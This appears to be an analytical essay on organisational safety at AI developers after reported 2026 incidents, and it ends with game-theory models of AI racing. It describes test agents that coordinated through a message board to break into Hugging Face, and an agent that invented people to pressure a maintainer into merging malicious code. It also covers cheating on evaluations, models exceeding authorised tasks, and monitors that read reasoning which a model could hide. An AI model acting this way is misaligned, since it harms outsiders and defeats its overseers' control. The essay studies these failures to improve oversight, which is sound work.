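Reason's model does not account for AI agents' ability to search for the holes. A barrier that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request. Forlini reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. The agents' attempts were not independent, since an agent that found a gap could tell the others. Accident investigators who borrow Reason's model from hospitals or airlines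 should therefore also ask how many attempts a safeguard would have to survive, a question the model was not designed to address.

### Normalisation of deviance

Neither theory explains much about why people carry on after seeing a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had first found damage to a ring in 1981, after the shuttle programme's second flight. The design allowed for no damage, but NASA and the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, studied the damage, concluded that the joint would still hold and recorded the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, staff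 compared it with what they had already accepted.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing bad has followed them yet. She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, including those for deciding which risks were acceptable, although many people had assumed that they knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. The manager in the hypothetical chain made the same kind of error, though much less formally, by ignoring a report because earlier ones had come to nothing.

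The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch temperature so far. After NASA's managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers discussed it privately and withdrew it. The senior officials who gave the final approval never learned of the argument. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's divisions and reporting lines keep information from people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything.

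Structural secrecy seems to describe OpenAI better than normalisation does. The June responders had found the message board, but eight days later the leaders handling a related incident did not know about it. Showing normalisation would require evidence that the same people saw repeated violations and came to accept them, and the public timeline shows three episodes, possibly involving three different groups. The on-call staff may also have had a simpler reason for letting the run continue. A hacking test would be expected to set off hacking alerts, and staff would need a clear rule to tell an agent doing the test from one attacking the laboratory.

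Vaughan's theory rests on one detailed case, chosen because it ended in disaster, and not everyone at Thiokol had come to accept the damage. The engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo six months before the launch that a failed joint could kill the crew. An explanation based on shared culture has to account for people like him and for why they lost the argument.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

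The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but AISI had deliberately given its agents access so that its tests would show what a capable attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused.

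AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no system for watching these tests as they ran. In the most serious case, an outsider's caution prevented the harm. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warning that detection after the fact will not be enough.

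Perrow's and Reason's theories add little here because there was no barrier for the agents to get past. Vaughan's comes closer. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. But at NASA, staff accepted more and more damage to a joint whose design stayed much the same, whereas AISI kept the same rule while the models changed. An investigator looking for a gradual lowering of standards at AISI would have found none, and would have done better to ask when anyone had last reconsidered the rule and which models they had in mind.

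Other organisations had similar incidents that summer. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins that its transcript search had found, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports a similar disclosure by Meta. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's incident as one of several across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests in response and resumed most testing around the start of October. Organisations had commonly run such tests with open internet access and disabled filters, so an inquiry that blamed only one organisation's on-call staff would miss a cause that several of them shared.

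### What the set-up does not explain

AISI's figures show the limits of the organisational theories, which treat the technology as a source of faults and focus on the people who should have contained them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the five other models in none of their 44. All seven worked for the same institute under broadly the same conditions, so the conditions alone cannot explain the difference. Some of the difference may reflect ability, since a weaker model might try less or fail sooner. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by the intended route.

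AISI (2026) followed up in October with an inquiry into how the models' own failure to respect limits had contributed to the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) separately studies the same question and notes that AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default. AISI still holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That seems right, so an investigator should not accept "the model misbehaved" as a complete explanation.

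People also influence how models behave. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents had received rewards in training for cheating and for probing their surroundings. Staff had chosen the tasks and the rewards, although they did not intend the result, so the inquiry has to examine decisions made well before the first alert.

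### Allowing for hindsight

Investigators know how an incident ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent. Readers who were told that the British had won judged from the same account that the chance had been about 57 per cent. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the effect persisted.

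The Challenger accident shows how people can miss a pattern in data they already have. The presidential commission found that all four launches at 63°F or colder had damaged the O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. On the night before the launch, the engineers had concentrated on flights with damage, and because one of these had taken place at 75°F, the link with cold looked weak. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used the records of earlier flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. The estimate was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, the temperature of the launch, and about 2 per cent at 60°F. The three statisticians were working after the accident, however, and knew which question to ask.

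On 21 July, AISI published a finding that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, and OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Four days later, AISI's own agents began attacking outsiders. Neither the finding nor the announcement concerned models that used access their testers had given them to deceive real people, so it would be the same mistake to call them clear warnings.

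Judging the decision of 27 June fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 hacking tests a year, five of which would lead to a real break-in. Its alarm goes off in four of those five and in 5 per cent of the harmless tests, or about 50. Any one alert then has only a 7 per cent chance of being serious. But if stopping the test would prevent the break-in, the developer should still stop it whenever a break-in would do more than about 13 times as much harm as stopping a test, as an attack on another company almost certainly would. On these figures, the on-call staff could have been right that the alert was probably harmless and still wrong to let the run continue.

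One precaution is to mix the June alert with others from the same months and show them all to security staff who do not know which one preceded the break-in. If most of them would have stopped the run on the information available then, the decision was poor. If few would have, the fault lies more with the rules or training than with the people on call.

Outsiders cannot trace an incident at OpenAI to its organisational causes without the company's records. METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 transcripts, but their review concentrated on 7 to 13 July and on what the agents did, so the account of what staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.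 METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with the right to run the models and examine their training data.

Such access would help explain the models' behaviour, but explaining the on-call decision would also require internal messages and interviews. Vaughan had both, partly because the presidential commission had questioned witnesses in public and NASA's documents had gone to the National Archives. Some of OpenAI's records may become public through the courts. Axios reports that in August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in, and that other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

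## Organising an AI developer so that mistakes are caught

The incidents of July 2026 showed that developers need to decide several things before the next alert: who may stop a training run or a release, who must approve a restart, which concerns staff must escalate, how staff report near misses, and who checks the company from outside. Each decision adds a safeguard, and how much it protects depends largely on whether it would fail when the others do.

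Haste can undo much of the benefit of having several safeguards. Four independent safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time all fail together only one time in 10,000. If haste raises each rate to 30 per cent, all four fail together 81 times in 10,000, because tripling each of the four rates multiplies their product by 3^4. A developer that rushes half the time would therefore have about 41 total failures in 10,000, nearly all of them during the rushed periods. Calculating from each safeguard's average failure rate of 20 per cent would give only 16.

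A single cause that disables several safeguards at once can do more damage than haste. If such a cause disables all four safeguards 5 per cent of the time, the chance of total failure is about 5 per cent, however good each safeguard is otherwise. Adding a fifth safeguard barely changes that chance if the same cause disables it too, but one that the cause does not affect cuts it to about 0.5 per cent, even if that safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. A developer should therefore look for safeguards that do not share staff, assumptions or deadlines with the ones it already has.

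### Stopping and restarting

When OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the June alert, the test was going to continue unless someone made a case for stopping it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took about three days to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's servers, but it may be too slow for other attacks. During the same break-in, one agent gave another a six-minute deadline. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the activity automatically.

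The number of needless pauses under such a rule depends on how quickly staff can recognise false alarms. A developer might have 54 severe alerts a year, four of them real. If staff can clear 40 of the 50 false ones within half an hour, the rule leads to ten needless pauses and stops all four dangerous runs, as long as nobody clears a real alert by mistake.

The alert is the weak point. OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It now requires them whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Fortune cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. If a model did learn to hide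 them, the monitor might not page anyone, and the 30 minutes would not start.

The number of people who can stop a run also matters. Suppose four people see the evidence and each has a 40 per cent chance of recognising the danger. If any of them may stop the run, the chance that someone does is 87 per cent. It falls to 52 per cent if two must agree, and to 40 per cent if only one has the authority. Letting any of them stop a run also leads to more needless stops. If each of the four has a 5 per cent chance of stopping a harmless run, together they will stop about 19 per cent of such runs. Colleagues influence one another, so the real gain from sharing the authority would be smaller.

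Hospitals have tried giving junior staff this power. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a Michigan programme that gave intensive care units a checklist for inserting catheters and let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Across 103 units, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months, but the study had no comparison group. *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013), a study of English hospitals that copied the programme, found that infections were also falling in units that had not yet started it. The checklist and the nurses' authority therefore probably account for only part of the fall in Michigan.

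Restarting should require independent approval, because the people who most want to resume usually have a deadline. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July before its leaders understood what the agents' message board meant. A stricter rule would have required a written account of how the agents had gained control of the service, approved by someone who did not need the test results. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart, though its August summary does not identify them. After the break-in, it acted cautiously. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

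A month later, OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The model reportedly showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Safety tests can evidently stop a planned launch at OpenAI. But the company wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so nothing outside it would have prevented the model's release.

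### Escalation, near misses and dissent

The evaluator in the hypothetical chain reported to one manager, who could set her warning aside. Longer chains are worse, because if each of three managers passes on a serious concern 70 per cent of the time, only 34 per cent reach the top. An escalation rule removes this discretion by naming facts that staff must report directly to a duty officer. The best facts to name are those that people can recognise without judging their importance, such as an agent contacting an outside system or using a channel nobody approved, both of which OpenAI's staff saw in late May.

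AISI changed its tests to depend less on someone noticing trouble. Its staff must now justify giving agents internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. It also checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. These measures are fairly independent. Limits on internet access work even if a model disguises its reasoning, and a solvable task gives the model less reason to look for an unintended solution. AISI said in October that some of this work was unfinished.

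Developers can learn from near misses only if people report them, and people hesitate to report their own errors to someone who can punish them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim examined nine American industries and found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, so they suggest separate systems. American aviation has long had this separation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and handed the reports to NASA the following year because people were reluctant to report their mistakes to a body that could penalise them. NASA removes the names from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

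Reports from different groups cover incidents that other groups miss. Wei and Heim describe at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes for different kinds of worker, and cite an estimate that the agency's systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between airliners and wildlife. AI developers have no comparable shared system. If they had one, a warning based on OpenAI's observations in May could have reached AISI and Anthropic, which were running similar tests, before July.

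A developer that sets up such a channel should expect more reports and should not treat the increase as a sign of failure. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that those with better-regarded nurse managers recorded more drug errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit them. A manager who rewards low counts may discourage staff from reporting mistakes.

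Dissenters need a different kind of protection, because they usually have to be named and heard before the decision. Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol opposed the launch of Challenger and later told the presidential commission about the argument the night before the launch. His company demoted him and restored him only after members of Congress objected. An AI developer could attach written objections to the release file, so that whoever signs it has to read them.

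### High-reliability organisations and Sagan's objection

Some organisations run dangerous operations for years with few serious accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a company that ran a nuclear power plant, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their paper *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes carrier decks where even the lowest-ranking sailor must halt flight operations if they see a danger, and is not punished for being wrong. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned such observations into five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Staff pay attention to small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

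In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested this optimism against the history of American nuclear weapons. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support the optimism, but Sagan found many close calls, some of them caused by safeguards. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. It was monitoring the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could tell whether lost contact with the base meant an attack. If the bomber had hit the base, it could have destroyed the radar and killed its own crew at the same time, and commanders might have concluded that a war had begun.

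Backups add parts that interact, as Perrow warned, and they also change how people behave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan observes that people with a backup may leave the work to each other, or take greater risks because they feel protected. In the earlier arithmetic, a fifth independent safeguard should cut total failures from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. But if it makes the people behind the other four relax, so that each of those safeguards fails 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, total failures rise to 1.6 in 10,000, which is worse than with four safeguards alone. An AI developer could have this problem if its release team assumes that the monitors will catch whatever testing misses.

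Sagan also found that military organisations played down near misses or kept them secret within one unit, so others could not learn from them. AI developers have commercial and security reasons to do the same. Defenders of high reliability theory can answer that every one of Sagan's close calls ended safely, and that they never claimed accidents were impossible. But they chose the organisations they studied for their good records, which can come from luck as well as skill.

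Aviation is the best evidence that an industry can become much safer. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) puts the risk at one death per 13.7 million passenger boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one per 350,000 in 1968–1977. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts contributed, so the figures do not isolate the effect of good organisation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation's documented, externally validated software as a model for AI. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such validation can go wrong. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification on the FAA's behalf, and the aircraft's new flight-control software could act on data from a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

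The record of nuclear power is more mixed. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" in Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, where uncomfortable facts persisted despite formal compliance. In the United States, the regulator let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection by several weeks in the winter of 2001–02. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the pressure. Both countries had outside regulators, but they did not press the plants hard enough.

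*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hospital programme that reported a fall in serious safety events to zero over nine years. The post is sceptical of the figure, and Edmondson's finding gives another reason for doubt, because the count depended on what staff reported. The post also questions whether the principles transfer to AI research. Hospitals, reactors and aircraft carriers repeat much the same operations and usually find out quickly when they have made a mistake, whereas a research team is trying to do something new, and the results of a mistake may not appear for months.

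That objection seems wrong about routine operations such as starting a run, granting internet access and answering an alert, which staff can practise, count and improve. The failures of July were mostly in such work. The objection seems right about judging whether a new kind of model is safe, which is not routine. Deference to expertise is also harder to apply there, because the person who knows most about a model's design may know little about security. Air traffic controllers can also stop a departure without a competitor overtaking them, whereas an AI developer may fear being overtaken if it pauses.

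### Assessors from outside

Outside assessors are valuable mainly because they do not share the developer's deadlines. Until recently, most of them tested only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Earlier that year, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but the companies could withdraw at any time and decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

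Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes furthest. Since October, six METR employees have had company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those Anthropic's own risk staff use, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These categories can still cover a lot, as the heavy redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic's research show. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

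Anthropic compares the scheme with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejected that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* when Anthropic first proposed the scheme, because METR has too few staff, some of them have social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke its access. Bank examiners have legal powers, but even these do not guarantee that banks fix their problems. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 supervisory findings open against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. METR can publish what it learns, which examiners generally cannot, but it cannot order Anthropic to stop anything.

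In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four evaluators, each with its own agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company had earlier asked for time to fix the problems found before publication.

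The terms of each pilot are fairly tight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months on whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. Apollo is allowed to explain the limits on its work in public. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one limit is that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI approves its staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

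Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a serious gap, because an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the public would not learn of it if Transluce found the same tendencies in that model's successor.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's promise,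 which seems a fair reading of the terms.

Giving more people access to a model also makes its secrets more likely to leak. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on this problem and proposed matching the precautions to the type of access (RUSI, 2026).

### Government checks

Companies grant this access voluntarily. Governments can compel it, but most have been slow to do so. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The conditions have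 not been published, and in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so developers can hardly prepare for it. British testing before release is also voluntary, but *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has not ruled out legislation.

More jurisdictions are requiring AI developers to report incidents. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found such requirements only in China and the European Union. California then enacted a law requiring developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, but a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt. The law would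 not cover most near misses, so it does not replace a voluntary reporting system like aviation's.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover internal tests because it exempts research (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). If they are right, the Commission could act against a model on the market but not against a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

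## Working out when rivals will give up safety to win

Rules for stopping a dangerous test protect people only while the developer and the government behind it are willing to lose time. A company or state that expects a rival to take a decisive lead has a reason to cut testing, even if it understands the danger. Simple mathematical models can show how strong that reason is and what would weaken it. Because most of their inputs are guesses, these models cannot predict what a particular government will do, but they can show which guesses affect the results.

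### A leader and a pursuer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

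Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the pursuer has to choose a level just below s − D. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The pursuer therefore overtakes if

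s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

A leader whose safety level s exceeds D/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals, loses the race, so it chooses s = D/e. If D is at least as large as e, it can choose complete safety. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. The pursuer could catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent. The pursuer could catch up by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, but a 30 per cent chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 60 per cent chance of the leader's.

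The formula does not include the leader's own fear of losing. The leader cuts safety because of what the pursuer would otherwise do, so reassuring the pursuer about coming second leads the leader to cut safety less. Doubling the lead to 0.6 would have the same effect as halving the enmity, which is one of the better arguments for racing.

### Knowing more about rivals

More information can make this race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 25 per cent risk of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The risk is 50 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 52 per cent if both teams know both capabilities.

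When teams don't know their positions in the race, a small cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning. When they do know and the race is close, the same cut can turn certain defeat into victory, and the leader has to guard against it. In this example, teams that don't know their positions choose a safety level of 0.75. A race with known positions would be safer than that only if the gap between the teams exceeded 0.75, which happens one time in four.

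More information can increase the risk, but when enmity is low and the teams differ little in capability, revealing everything can be safer than letting each team know only about itself. Adding teams usually increases the risk. With public information, enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a reason for developers not to hide their progress. In its model, two firms can change their pace of development at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its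 rival responds.

The results differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to hold back on condition that their rivals do, and real developers do respond to each other, often within months. Even so, the 2013 result is a reason to be careful about publicising that a race is close when the rivals have no agreement to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of two firms, describes a race in which the danger is high and each firm would stop if and only if its rival did. Because the firms cannot observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition.

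### When a pause can hold

Two equal teams that know they are equal have no lead to trade for safety, so D is 0 and they abandon safety altogether. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, get a more hopeful result by changing the choices available to the rivals. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. Neither state can get ahead by cutting safety slightly more than the other, and the faster state does not always win.

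The outcome depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when a rival's safe win is as good as one's own, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty determines how far a head start or extra speed improves a state's chance of winning.

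W and C together replace the older model's enmity term, e, which would equal W/(1 + C). A very costly catastrophe is therefore equivalent to low enmity, because losing to the rival is mild by comparison.

A simplified illustration shows how the model works. Assume that the states are equal and the winner takes all, so that a rival's safe win is worth 0. A state that races beats a pausing rival 90 per cent of the time. Two states that make the same choice each win half the time. The payoffs to state A are:

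| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| **A races** | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If A races alone, for example, it wins 90 per cent of the time and 85 per cent of those wins are safe, so the probability of a safe win is 0.765. The other 15 per cent of its wins are catastrophes, which have a probability of 0.135.

Suppose first that B pauses. By racing, A raises its chance of a safe win by 26.5 percentage points, from 50 to 76.5 per cent, but also creates a 13.5 per cent risk of catastrophe. A gains from racing only if C is below 26.5/13.5, or about 1.96. Above that value, a mutual pause is stable because neither state gains by breaking it.

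If B races, A has much less reason to pause. Pausing lowers A's chance of a safe win by 32.5 points, from 42.5 to 10 per cent, but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 13.5 per cent, because B will probably win and may cause a catastrophe itself. A mutual race therefore stays stable until C reaches 32.5/1.5, or about 21.7.

When C is below 1.96, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by racing, though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Between 1.96 and 21.7, they are in a trust game like Jervis's stag hunt, where each wants to do what the other does. As the danger grows, each needs less confidence that the other will pause. A should pause if it is at least 67 per cent sure that B will pause when C is 3, 38 per cent when C is 5, and 14 per cent when C is 10. Above 21.7, each state should pause even if the other races.

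Roussel and colleagues call these situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Their fourth, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice, racing still multiplies a state's odds by nine, and C is 4. The leader then does best to pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard does best to race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10 to 50 per cent.

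The thresholds depend heavily on how much speed a state gains by racing. If a racer beat a pausing rival 60 per cent of the time instead of 90, a mutual pause would be stable once C exceeded 0.11, and a mutual race would stop being stable at 0.42. The level of risk matters as much. If racing carried a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and still won 90 per cent of the time, a mutual pause would hold only if C exceeded 43. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how much speed it gains and how much risk it adds, and nobody has measured either.

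The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys. In one of them, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. They were judging advanced AI in general rather than the extra danger from racing. The model also assumes that a pause is perfectly safe, which is optimistic.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and two events from 2023, the Bletchley Park summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. The polls show widespread public concern, but C in the model is the cost that governments perceive. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so evidence from 2023 is a poor guide to how his administration weighs the danger.

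### The case for racing

People who favour racing are often well aware of the risks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing from four beliefs: artificial general intelligence is feasible soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, national security depends on who gets that power, and a rival is racing or soon will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case forcefully in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, arguing that the survival of the free world would be at stake.

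The US government has adopted much of this language. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration called it imperative that America and its allies win the race, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Critics of a moratorium object more narrowly to acting alone. After a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that an American ban would give China an enormous advantage.

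This argument concerns the column of the payoff table where B races. In that column, racing is the better choice even for a state that thinks losing control would be twenty times as bad as a safe win would be good.

Racing could also serve safety. A country with a long lead can use some of it to take precautions, as the leader does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Alignment research may also need powerful systems to study and to help with the work, in which case a slowdown would delay that research too. Advocates of racing also argue that each year of delay postpones the good that advanced AI could do in medicine and economic growth.

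### Replies to the case

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premise that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and argue that this makes racing self-defeating. A state's nuclear-armed rivals would have a reason to attack before it could gain the power to overwhelm them. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals had not understood what superintelligence means, if it could hide the project, or if the rivals expected to win. Rivals who had not understood would not be racing, so there would be no reason to race them. The project would need data centres so large that hiding them would be very hard. Rivals who expected to win would have to be close behind, so the United States would not have enough of a lead to slow down for safety.

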